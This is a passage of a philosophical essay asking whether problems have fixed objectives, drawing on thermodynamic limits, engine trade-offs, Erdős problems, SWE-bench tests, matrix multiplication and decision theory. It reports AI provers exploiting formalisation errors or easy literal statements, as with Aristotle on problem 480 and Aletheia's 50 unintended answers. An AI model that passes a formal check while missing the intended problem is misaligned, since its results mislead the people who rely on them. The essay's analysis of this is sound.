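Deutsch defines a problem as a situation in which people experience conflicting ideas. For example, people once believed that lights need fuel, which runs out, and that unsupported things fall, yet the stars kept shining and seemed to stay where they were. The explanation that the stars are using up fuel and are in free fall removed the conflict. Deutsch thinks people make progress by guessing at explanations, looking for errors in them and replacing them with better ones. He calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary, meaning that it can't easily be adapted to account for whatever people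 observe.

Deutsch's strongest evidence is that theories can conflict without anybody wanting them to. Deutsch (2015), in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, notes that quantum theory and general relativity are inconsistent with each other, so at least one must be false. Physicists discovered this conflict, and presumably many of them did not want it.

But evaluators have a larger role in his account than his conclusion suggests. He says a conflict becomes a problem when somebody experiences it. A conjuring trick, for example, may bore a young child who has not yet learned to expect anything different. He says there can also be a problem when things are not as they should be, but only by "our current criterion of how they should be". His account of scientific method also applies to people who know about the existing theories and want to improve them.

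Deutsch also distinguishes between a truer explanation and a better one. The truth of a theory's claims is objective and never changes, but the quality of an explanation depends on what else people know at the time. When neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light, general relativity had a problem until physicists traced the result to a badly attached optical cable, though the theory was no less true in the meantime. Deutsch accepts that a good explanation can be less true than a bad one. He also says "truer" and "better" are only partial orderings, so there may be no way to rank two theories with different flaws.

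So his account supports a fixed standard of truth, but not a single ranking of all theories. The claim that truth is everybody's objective goes further. Deutsch has a good practical argument for it, which is that people who wanted food, warmth or safety made little progress until they learned to find good explanations. Nearly everyone therefore has a reason to want true theories, whatever else they want. But this reason still comes from their concerns, and someone satisfied with a comforting falsehood may not share the aim.

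Deutsch extends objective progress to morality and art. Physics Today's reviewer of *The Beginning of Infinity* finds the prospect of objective correctness outside science appealing, but is not fully convinced that good music is hard to vary in the way a good explanation is. Deutsch also writes in the book that our values and objectives can continue to improve indefinitely. If he is right, an evaluator's criterion can be mistaken, just as a theory can. A false theory conflicts with the way the world is, but it is much less clear what a mistaken value conflicts with.

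### Limits that apply to everyone

According to *The Beginning of Infinity*, every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. Two of the best-known prohibitions concern engines and computers. Both follow from the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that the total entropy (a measure of disorder) of an engine or computer and its surroundings can never fall.

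The French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the limit for engines in 1824, before physicists had the concept of entropy. Consider an engine that takes heat from a furnace at 600 kelvin (327°C) and releases waste heat into surroundings at 300 kelvin (27°C). When 1,000 joules of heat leave the furnace, its entropy falls by 1,000/600, or about 1.67 joules per kelvin. The entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much, which takes 500 joules of waste heat, because 500/300 is also about 1.67. At most 500 joules are left to do useful work. The maximum efficiency is therefore 50%, or in general

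1 − *T*<sub>cold</sub>/*T*<sub>hot</sub>,

and it makes no difference whether the engine runs on steam, air or something nobody has thought of.

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived the corresponding limit for erasing information in 1961. A bit of memory can hold a 0 or a 1. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, turns two equally likely possibilities into one and lowers the memory's entropy by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. The computer must compensate by releasing at least *kT* ln 2 of heat into its surroundings, where *T* is their temperature. At 300 kelvin, this is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit, so one joule could in theory erase about 350 billion billion bits. The limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that never discards information can in principle avoid it.

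These numbers stay the same whatever an evaluator cares about. Engineers can also compare an engine or computer with them instead of with the best one built so far.

A physical limit does not by itself set an objective. Landauer's bound gives the least heat that erasing a bit can release, but it does not imply that less heat is better. A data centre owner would want less heat because cooling is expensive, while someone using an old computer to warm a cold room would not mind more.

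### One engine, several best settings

Carnot's limit is a problematic objective because an engine running at Carnot efficiency delivers no power. It looks like a better candidate because it seems obvious that an engine should waste as little heat as possible.

Heat flows only from a hotter thing to a colder one, so the gas inside the engine has to be cooler than the furnace to take in heat and warmer than the surroundings to release it. To reach 50% efficiency, the gas would have to match the furnace at 600 kelvin while taking in heat and the surroundings at 300 kelvin while releasing it, so no heat would flow. An engine can get close to this limit only by running very slowly.

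In 1975, the physicists Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn published a simple model of an engine that has to deliver power. Its only losses occur where heat enters and leaves the gas, and the rate of flow at each end is proportional to the difference in temperature. They found that the engine delivers the most power when its efficiency is

1 − √(*T*<sub>cold</sub>/*T*<sub>hot</sub>).

Between 600 and 300 kelvin this is 1 − √0.5, or about 29%, however well or badly the two ends conduct heat.

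The table below applies a continuously running version of the model to a small engine that passes 20 watts of heat at each end for every degree of difference between the gas and the reservoir. At the 40% setting, for example, the gas takes in heat at 550 kelvin and releases it at 330. The temperature differences are 50 and 30 degrees, so the engine takes in 20 × 50 = 1,000 watts and releases 20 × 30 = 600, leaving 400 watts of power. The last column assumes the owner pays 7 cents per kilowatt-hour for heat and sells the power for 25.

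| Efficiency | Heat taken in | Power delivered | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,250 W | 450 W | −4.5 cents |
| 29% | 1,757 W | 515 W | 0.6 cents |
| 40% | 1,000 W | 400 W | 3.0 cents |
| 45% | 545 W | 245 W | 2.3 cents |
| 50% | 0 W | 0 W | 0 cents |

An owner who has to pump out a flooding mine as fast as possible should choose 29%. One who wants to make money at these prices should choose 40%, which is the most profitable setting, including those between the rows. Someone with little fuel and plenty of time should run the engine as close to 50% as that time allows.

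Physics determines how much power the engine gives at each efficiency, but not how much fuel a watt of power is worth. The prices settle that for the owner who wants a profit, and they come from people. (A measure of general intelligence raises a similar question about how much each task should count.)

The 20% setting uses more heat than the 29% setting and delivers less power, so it is worse for anyone who wants more power from less fuel, which includes most engine owners. But an owner who warms a greenhouse with the waste heat might prefer the 20% setting, because it releases 1,800 watts of that heat instead of about 1,240.

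The 29% figure is also less secure than Carnot's 50%. No engine of any design can exceed Carnot's limit, but the 29% comes from a particular model and would change if heat flowed by a different rule.

### Fixed answers to chosen questions

The engine supports the intermediate view that verdicts are objective once somebody has chosen a criterion, but that the criterion does not follow from mathematics or physics. As with the two batteries, people who don't care about money can still check that the 40% setting makes more money than the 45% setting.

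Most of the evidence for fixed objectives fits the view that the answer to a question is fixed but the choice of question is not, which is also the main reply to the fixed-objective view. Goldbach's conjecture has a fixed answer for anyone who asks about it. Kolmogorov's reductions hold for anyone who has specified what counts as a solution. Deutsch's better explanations are better for people who want to understand the world.

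Popper's account of how problems arise suggests a rejoinder. He described the growth of knowledge as a cycle that starts with a problem. People propose a tentative theory, try to eliminate its errors, and unintentionally create new problems in the process. He thought that aims develop in a similar way, like a path in the jungle. An animal pushes through the undergrowth to get to water, others follow because it is easier, and eventually they make a path that none of them planned. The path may then give the animals new needs and aims.

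If this is right, people have less choice about their problems than the reply implies. Suppose some herders start counting their goats only to share them out equally. They will find that they can divide 12 goats into equal groups in several ways, but 13 only into single animals. They have come across prime numbers without looking for them. Similarly, a mine owner who wants an engine only to pump out water will soon be interested in fuel, and then in why the engine wastes so much of it. People with different starting points could easily arrive at the same questions.

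This reply explains why mathematicians and engineers often feel that their problems existed before they found them. It narrows the choice of question but doesn't remove it. Popper's cycle starts with an existing problem, and each turn can produce more new problems than anybody has time to pursue. Popper said that scientists have to guess which lines of research will be fruitful. An aim that grew out of another aim can also disappear with it, as the mine owner's interest in efficiency might if the mine closed.

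### What each side still owes

Defenders of fixed objectives need an example of a ranking, not just a fact or a limit, that holds before anyone has a criterion. Their best candidate may be consistency. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so a contradictory theory is no use as a guide to anyone, whatever their purpose. Avoiding contradictions therefore comes close to an objective that every user of theories shares. But it applies only to evaluators that use theories, and many consistent theories are false or useless, so it would rank very few of the options people choose between.

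Supporters of the evaluator-relative view can explain how a criterion fails to serve a further aim. They still have to explain how an ultimate aim could be mistaken, because they cannot appeal to a better standard without saying whose it is. They also need to account for discovery. When physicists found that quantum theory and general relativity conflict, they seemed to be finding a problem that was already there. Supporters can reply that the physicists had wanted a consistent account of nature all along, but should then explain why so many people who share few other aims share that one.

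## Whether a formal statement settles what the problem is

If mathematics fixes some objectives on its own, its open problems should be the clearest examples, and a computer-checked proof should close them. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, so an accepted proof leaves little to argue about. But Lean checks the proof against a formal statement that somebody wrote, which may differ from the problem people wanted to solve. Programmers have the same difficulty with test suites. In both fields, people have rejected solutions that passed the check and defended solutions that failed it.

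### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, collects on a website. In November 2025, Harmonic's program Aristotle found a proof for problem 124 and wrote it in Lean.

The version that Aristotle solved is about sums of powers. Take the powers of 3, 4 and 7:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

The powers of 3, 4 and 7 form three lists, each starting with 1. Erdős asked whether every large enough whole number is a sum of different entries from lists like these, counting the 1 in each list as a separate entry. His question covers any set of bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(base − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 only just qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

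The answer is yes, and the proof is short. In order of size, the entries are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. Suppose the entries so far make every number from 0 up to their total, *S*. If the next entry, *N*, is at most *S* + 1, then including it makes every number up to *S* + *N*. This condition always holds. For each base *d*, the powers that are less than *N* add up to at least (*N* − 1)/(*d* − 1), and the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, so *S* is at least *N* − 1.

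In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread by Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue on a forum for Lean users, Kevin Buzzard warned that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was right. Bloom replied that it was a correct version of a question Erdős had asked in two obscure collections in 1997. But Erdős and three colleagues had asked a harder question in a 1996 paper, and the proof did not appear to answer it. The harder question leaves out the 1s and requires that the bases have no common factor. The list for 3, 4 and 7 then starts 3, 4, 7, 9. The sums miss 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and 15, among others, and the short argument fails at its first step.

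Bloom thought Erdős might have known the easy argument and miswritten the question in 1997. He called this pure speculation and noticed weak evidence against it. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which suggests that its four authors had overlooked it.

Lean confirmed that the 1997 statement is true, but it couldn't settle whether Aristotle had solved "Erdős problem 124", because that number referred to two questions. Joseph Myers remarked in the same thread that there is no clear division between solved and unsolved problems. For example, the literal statement is sometimes much easier than the intended one, and mathematicians can reword it to keep the idea while ruling out the easy argument.

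Problem 124 at least had a formal statement that matched something Erdős wrote. On problem 480, Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formalisation, according to the mathematical physicist John Baez. *From 67% to 97%*, a personal post by Igor Rivin (2026), gives figures for 823 textbook problems that Aristotle itself had to translate into Lean and then prove. It produced a verified proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the translations matched the problem in the book.

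### Fifty correct answers to unintended questions

Google DeepMind tried the same thing on a larger scale. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Aletheia, a research program built on the Gemini model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, checked them itself and put forward 212 as possibly correct. Mathematicians marked 12 of these as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, and graded the other 200 as follows.

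| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the problem he meant | 13 | 6.5% |

Nearly four-fifths of the 63 technically correct answers were therefore mathematically worthless. Most of these used the wrong convention, because nobody had told Aletheia which definitions Bloom's site uses, and terms such as "complete" have more than one legitimate meaning. In a few cases, the website or Erdős had left something out of the problem statement.

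Four-fifths is probably higher than the share of faulty statements across the whole site, because misformalised conjectures tend to be easier to resolve, according to *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about number sequences. A program that tries every problem will succeed most often where the statement is accidentally easy. Faulty statements also aren't inevitable. *OEIS Open* describes an earlier project in which a human reviewed all 44 conjectures that an AI system had resolved and found no misformalisations.

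Only five of the 13 good answers were new in whole or in part. The other eight were to problems that already had published solutions. The count of new answers had been nine until experts searched the literature more thoroughly, and a later summary, *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, puts it at four. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five deserved its own research paper. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) likewise calls the Erdős results of that winter low-hanging fruit.

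Later results were harder to dismiss. An amateur used ChatGPT to settle a question about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Terence Tao, a mathematician who tracks AI work on these problems, said that people had looked at this one and gone wrong at the first step. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that one of the company's models disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026.

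Problem 75 best shows how people worked out what Erdős, who died in 1996, had meant. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs, and its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours that will give joined points different colours. Erdős asked whether a graph can need ℵ<sub>1</sub> colours (the smallest uncountable infinity) even though every large finite piece of it contains many points with no lines between them. In a stronger version, those unjoined points must make up at least a fixed fraction of every piece.

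Aletheia answered both versions. For the stronger one, it described a graph in which the fraction is at least a quarter. One step was invalid, and the researchers had to repair it by assuming the continuum hypothesis, that no infinity lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. But the graph has more than ℵ<sub>1</sub> points, and the corrected question allows only ℵ<sub>1</sub>. Bloom's site had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper, so the flaw was in Erdős's wording.

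Feng and colleagues learned this from outside experts, and an earlier paper supports it. A 1982 paper by Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi already essentially contained an answer to the stronger version as misstated, so it is unlikely that Erdős was asking for that answer in 1995.

### Tests that reject working programs

In software, the check often errs in the other direction. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. Each task describes a fault or a missing feature, and the model has to change the code without seeing the tests that decide whether its change passes. These tests come from the project's own fix.

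OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%), often because the tests rejected working code.

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details that the solution didn't need. One task asked a diagram-drawing program to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so any solution that used another name failed.
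- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description reported that a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic missed the root zero. The original repair had also dealt with two other faults, and the tests checked all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing, so the fault rate for the whole set is probably lower. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the 500, and nobody audited the other 362 in this study. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in about 30% of that set's 731 public tasks.

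Some models passed tests that a newcomer to the project could hardly have passed. One task required an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that the developers had added this parameter in a later version. Passing such a test shows that the model knew which fix the developers had made, so a model may fail simply because it lacked that knowledge.

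In the audit, the engineers concluded that the code was correct and the tests it failed were wrong, so they were judging both by something other than the tests, presumably what the person who reported the fault wanted. If the tests defined the problem, as in McCarthy's definition, code that failed them could not be a solution, and the audit would make no sense.

In the root-finding case, though, the person who reported the missing root wanted one fault repaired, while the developer who wrote the repair wanted to deal with three. Both problems are definite, and the tests match the developer's. The mistake was pairing those tests with the reporter's description.

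### Counting multiplications and timing chips

Matrix multiplication seems to leave less room for misunderstanding. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and everyone agrees on what the product of two matrices is. The open question is how to compute it most efficiently.

The standard method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven but needs more additions. Shmuel Winograd soon proved that six are not enough, and that limit holds for everybody. Strassen's method also works when each entry is itself a matrix, so applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

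Two Google DeepMind systems searched for ways to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. AlphaTensor, which Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues published in 2022, treated the search as a game in which each move used up one multiplication. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps those that score well. Both found one for 4 × 4 matrices, with restrictions.

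| Method | Multiplications for 4 × 4 | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | none |
| Strassen, applied twice (1969) | 49 | none |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | uses complex numbers |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0 |
| Waksman (1970) | 46 | entries must be ordinary numbers, not grids |

Later in 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic found a 48-multiplication method that does not need complex numbers. Abraham Waksman had needed only 46 multiplications more than fifty years earlier (last row of the table), but his method relies on *ab* being equal to *ba*, which holds for numbers but not for grids. It therefore can't be applied to grids of grids, which is how the savings build up. Multiplying two grids with 4,096 rows and columns by repeating the 4 × 4 step six times takes about 13.8 billion multiplications with Strassen's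 method, 12.2 billion with a 48-multiplication method and 68.7 billion with the school method.

"The fewest multiplications for a 4 × 4 product" therefore has a fixed answer only after someone has specified the arithmetic and whether the method must work when the matrix entries are themselves matrices. Researchers who want to multiply large matrices have a good reason to require that it does, but that reason comes from their goal.

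People who run the programs usually care about time, and the number of multiplications is a poor guide to that. On a modern chip, an addition takes about as long as a multiplication, and fetching numbers from memory can take longer than either. Fawzi and colleagues rewarded AlphaTensor for speed on an Nvidia graphics processor and, separately, on one of Google's own chips, and got two different algorithms. Both were roughly a tenth faster than the standard routine on large matrices, and each did best on the chip it was tuned for.

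AlphaEvolve's most useful result in matrix multiplication was a speedup that did not reduce the number of multiplications. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a routine used in training Gemini by 23%, by finding a better way to cut large matrices into tiles. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions AlphaEvolve's "faster matrix-multiplication algorithms", where "faster" could mean fewer multiplications or a shorter running time.

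Theorists use a third measure, the exponent. If the work for *N* × *N* matrices grows in proportion to *N*<sup>ω</sup>, they want the smallest possible ω. The school method has an exponent of 3 and Strassen's about 2.81, and by 2024 Josh Alman and colleagues had reached about 2.37. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed 2.25. According to a summary of the result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), nobody has yet found a case where the method is faster in practice.

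An exponent leaves out constant factors, which can be very large. Suppose a method took 10<sup>12</sup> × *N*<sup>2.25</sup> steps, where the school method takes *N*<sup>3</sup>. It would take fewer steps only for matrices with more than 10<sup>16</sup> rows, which no computer could store. The method would still be a great advance for someone who wants to know how the difficulty of multiplication grows with *N*, but it would be of no use to someone who needs to multiply matrices on a chip.

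### Which of 722 results matter

The claim about matrix multiplication was one of hundreds. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 open problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports 372 solved problems, 127 of them with machine-checkable proofs. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports 300 results with formal proofs, perhaps because it counts manuscripts instead of problems. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, and many others have not yet been independently checked.

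According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so correctness was not the only filter. Lean could not have judged their significance.

Many mathematicians object to using open problems to test AI models, and checking the proofs would not resolve their objection. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, warned in an open letter that the practice could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter, which is titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

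Even if all 372 solutions had flawless Lean proofs, the medallists' complaint would stand, because they value a proof largely for what people learn from it. David Bessis argues, as reported in Physics World, that checking proofs in Lean may make this worse, since people can't always follow a proof written for Lean. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said the model had solved one of his favourite problems, but he could not understand the paper and as a journal editor would have binned it.

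An incorrect proof can also matter. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Eleven years later, Percy Heawood found a mistake in it, but Kempe's method of swapping two colours along a chain of regions became part of the proof that succeeded in 1976.

This doesn't make importance a matter of taste. One manuscript claims to prove a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where the zeta function equals zero and, through that, how the prime numbers are distributed. The full hypothesis rules out zeros whose real part is greater than 1/2, and the manuscript claims to rule them out above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, said that a human who had done this would get an instant Fields Medal. Specialists who agree on little else would probably agree with him, because much of number theory depends on where those zeros are.

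A defender of fixed objectives who appeals to a theorem's connections, as with Goldbach's conjecture, still needs someone to say which consequences are worth having. Infinitely many statements follow from any theorem, and most of them are as dull as the theorem with "and 2 + 2 = 4" added. Bloom made a similar judgement for *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a test for AI systems. The test uses Lean to determine whether a system has solved a problem, but Bloom picked the 68 problems out of 652 for their interest and difficulty.

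### Whether the intended problem was definite all along

Defenders of fixed objectives have a good reply to most of these cases. They can argue that a formalisation is wrong only if it misstates a problem that was already definite. The experts rejected the answer to problem 75 after comparing it with the problem Erdős had meant and finding that a condition was missing. On this account, the intended problem was definite from the beginning and somebody wrote it down incorrectly, so a bad formalisation is not evidence against fixed problems.

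Vaught's conjecture, a well-known problem in logic, fits the reply well. The usual wording is that a theory of a certain kind has either countably many countable models or as many as there are real numbers. The continuum hypothesis immediately implies this, because it rules out any infinity between the two. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, rejected that wording for this reason. Logicians did not take the quick proof to mean that the problem was easy. They agree that a more careful wording, which the continuum hypothesis does not trivialise, captures what they were after.

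The reply works less well for problem 124, where two definite questions exist and the evidence about which one Erdős meant in 1997 is mixed. He may not have distinguished between them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a library of problems written in Lean, encourages contributors to submit several formal versions of one informal claim, partly to resolve ambiguities. If every informal claim had a single definite meaning, one correct version would be enough for that purpose.

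Even where the intended problem is clear, the reply faces a further difficulty. The 1982 paper counts as evidence about problem 75 because it shows something about Erdős, namely what he already knew when he wrote the 1995 paper. Both the flawed question and the corrected one are precise, and nothing in the mathematics determines which one he was asking. So the reply explains convincingly how a formal statement can be mistaken, but the mistake is a failure to match somebody's intention, as the evaluator-relative view would predict.

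A defender might say that Erdős's intention only helped the experts find a question that was better anyway. Mathematicians often repair a problem statement without consulting its author, by asking what would make the problem worth solving. If they nearly always arrive at the same repair, perhaps the mathematics determines it.

An experiment could test whether the mathematics or the intention of whoever posed a problem determines what the problem is. Feng and colleagues said they would propose revised statements for the 50 problems that Aletheia had answered in an unintended sense. Other mathematicians could revise the same 50 independently, without knowing who posed them or when. If their revisions of each problem were logically equivalent, that would suggest that the mathematics, or at least a training that all mathematicians share, determines the question. If the revisions agreed only after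 the mathematicians had seen other papers by the person who posed the problem, the question would depend on that person's intention.

Problems by living authors would make a clearer test, since the author could say which repair was right. The informative cases would be those where the repairers all agreed but the author disagreed. If mathematicians then said that the author had misunderstood the problem, they would be treating it as something that exists apart from the person who posed it. They might instead say that the repairers had found a different and more interesting problem, which would leave the author to decide what the original problem was.

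## Whether any ranking holds for every evaluator

If one option ranked above another by every evaluator's criterion, it would not matter whose criterion was used. Decision theorists have found such cases, and they are the best evidence that something can be an improvement without reference to any particular evaluator. But each case holds only for a limited set of evaluators, and widening that set leaves fewer options that all of them rank the same way.

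### Better for everyone in a class

The 12-hour battery weighing 290 grams dominates the old one because it runs longer and weighs less. Economists call this Pareto dominance. An option is Pareto optimal if no available option dominates it. If the only batteries on sale are the old one and the 420-gram one, both are Pareto optimal, since one is lighter and the other runs longer.

Stochastic dominance extends the idea to uncertain outcomes. Suppose batteries of an older type run for 8, 10 or 12 hours with equal chances, and those of a newer type for 9, 11 or 13. Some newer batteries will run out before some older ones, but however many hours a buyer needs, a newer battery is at least as likely to last that long. So nobody who likes longer running times will prefer the older type, provided they judge a gamble by its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the values they put on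 its outcomes.

A third type always runs for exactly 10 hours, the same as the older type's average. A photographer who needs 12 hours for a wedding would prefer the older type, which has a one-in-three chance of lasting that long. But nobody who values each extra hour less than the one before would prefer the older type. Economists call this relation between the two types second-order stochastic dominance. It ranks more pairs of options than ordinary stochastic dominance because it leaves out people like the photographer.

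Adding evaluators to a class can reduce the number of pairs that they all rank the same way, but never increase it. If the class included every possible criterion, no option would dominate another, because any ranking can be reversed. For example, someone who wants a battery to run out would rank a long-lasting one lower.

### Three guides to mushrooms

The American statistician David Blackwell found a ranking of information sources that holds for almost any preferences people might have. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, dates the result to 1951.

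Suppose half the mushrooms in a wood are poisonous, half are edible, and they all look alike. A forager could use any of three signals:

- Signal A is an app that is right about 80% of the mushrooms of each kind.
- Signal B is a friend who reads the app's verdict and, at random, reports the opposite a quarter of the time. The friend is right 65% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65.
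- Signal C is a test strip that turns red on every poisonous mushroom, and turns red or blue equally often on edible ones.

The forager can use the app to imitate the friend by tossing two coins and reversing the app's verdict whenever both land heads. She can therefore achieve anything with the app that she could achieve with the friend's verdicts, whether she is cautious or reckless, and whether she wants edible mushrooms or poisonous ones.

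Signal B is a garbling of signal A if B is A with added noise that doesn't depend on what the signals are about. Blackwell proved that A is at least as good as B for every expected-utility maximiser, in every decision, exactly when B is a garbling of A. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows that if B is not a garbling of A, then B is strictly better than A for some decision and some set of starting beliefs.

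For example, the forager makes the fewest mistakes with the test strip if she calls a mushroom edible when the strip turns blue and poisonous when it turns red. She will then be wrong about 25% of mushrooms, compared with 20% for the app. But all her mistakes with the strip are edible mushrooms she throws away, while half of the app's mistakes are poisonous mushrooms it calls edible.

The table below gives the value, in meals, of each signal for every mushroom she finds. Eating an edible mushroom is worth one meal, and leaving a mushroom is worth nothing.

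| Harm from eating a poisonous one | A (app) | B (friend) | C (strip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 meal | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 meals | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 meals | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the middle row, the app calls half the mushrooms edible and is right about four-fifths of those. Each one she eats gives her 0.8 of a meal on average, minus 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the risk of poisoning. Her net gain is 0.2 of a meal per mushroom eaten, or 0.1 per mushroom found. In the bottom row, she is better off not trusting the app at all. She should prefer the strip whenever a poisoning would be worse for her than losing 1.5 meals.

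Blackwell's test explains the pattern. She could use the strip to imitate the friend by saying "edible" after 35% of red results and 95% of blue ones. She would then call 35% of the poisonous mushrooms and 65% of the edible ones edible, just as the friend does. So C is at least as good as B for everyone. To imitate the app, she would have to say "edible" after 20% of red results and 140% of blue ones, which is impossible. She can't use the app to imitate the strip either, because the strip never turns blue for a poisonous mushroom, while the app gives each of its verdicts to some poisonous mushrooms.

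*Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) therefore describes Blackwell's ordering as partial. The ordering puts A and C above B but does not rank A against C. A forager who had both A and C would be at least as well off as with either alone. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) defines a smaller improvement on both, the least informative source that is at least as informative as each of them.

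Blackwell's ordering comes close to what defenders of fixed objectives need, because signal A is at least as good as signal B whatever the forager's criterion is. Supporters of the evaluator-relative view can answer that the ordering still ranks signals by how well they would serve a forager, and that if nobody used either signal, A would be more accurate than B but no better.

The ranking also applies only to the person making the decision, and decision makers are a much smaller group than evaluators. Suppose a poisoning would be as bad for the decision maker as losing 3 meals, and a rival wants the edible mushrooms for himself. He would rather she had B, because then she would leave all the mushrooms.

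### Free information

In 1967, the British statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who updates their beliefs by the rules of probability and then chooses the best action. Looking raises it if at least one possible finding would change what they do.

The proof is short. Without the strip, the forager has to treat every mushroom in the same way. With it, she can choose the best action after a red result and the best action after a blue one, and nothing stops her from choosing the same action after both. In symbols,

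average over results of max<sub>*a*</sub> *U*(*a* | result) ≥ max<sub>*a*</sub> *U*(*a*),

where *U*(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a*. Good's result also follows from Blackwell's, because a blank strip is a garbling of every signal. When a poisoning costs 3 meals, a forager with no guide eats nothing, and the strip is worth a quarter of a meal to her for every mushroom. It is worth nothing to someone who is allergic to all mushrooms.

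Good's proof strengthens Deutsch's point that nearly everyone has a reason to want true theories. The proof has limits, but it covers any goal, as long as some finding could affect how the person pursues it.

The most obvious limit is the money or time it takes to use a source, since even free evidence takes time to read. If a poisoning is as bad as losing one meal, the app is worth 0.15 of a meal more than the friend. If the money and time needed to use the app are worth more than that to the forager, the forager should ask the friend instead.

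Other people's reactions can also make information harmful. Suppose two farmers know that a flood will ruin one of their harvests, but not which. Both would like to agree to share whatever survives. If a forecaster names the farm before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Beforehand, both would have preferred not to hear the forecast, even though it was free. Good's proof doesn't cover this case because the forecast changes what the other farmer will agree to.

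The ranking may also change if people make decisions differently. Blackwell's forager has a single prior, a definite starting probability that a mushroom is edible. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) studies decision makers who have a set of priors instead. There, one source is at least as informative as another if multiplying its table of probabilities by some matrix gives the other's table, even if the matrix does not correspond to adding noise. By this rule, A, B and C are all equally informative. That makes sense for someone who wants to know what share of the whole wood is edible. If the friend calls 53% of a very large haul edible, then 60% of it really is (0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.53), so the forager can correct for the friend's unreliability across the haul, but not for a single mushroom.

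### No free lunch

McCarthy's overall score for problem-solving machines was a weighted sum of their steps, so it needed a weight for every problem. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) showed how much such a total depends on the weights. They proved that if a search algorithm does especially well on one class of objective functions, worse performance on the others offsets the gain. If every possible function counts equally, the gains and losses cancel exactly, and no algorithm beats choosing at random.

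For example, suppose three candidates, *a*, *b* and *c*, each score either 0 or 1. Each assignment of scores is an objective function, so there are eight possible functions. The search may try two candidates and succeeds if either scores 1.

| Scores of *a*, *b*, *c* | Search that tries *a*, then *b* | Search that tries *c*, then *b* |
|---|---|---|
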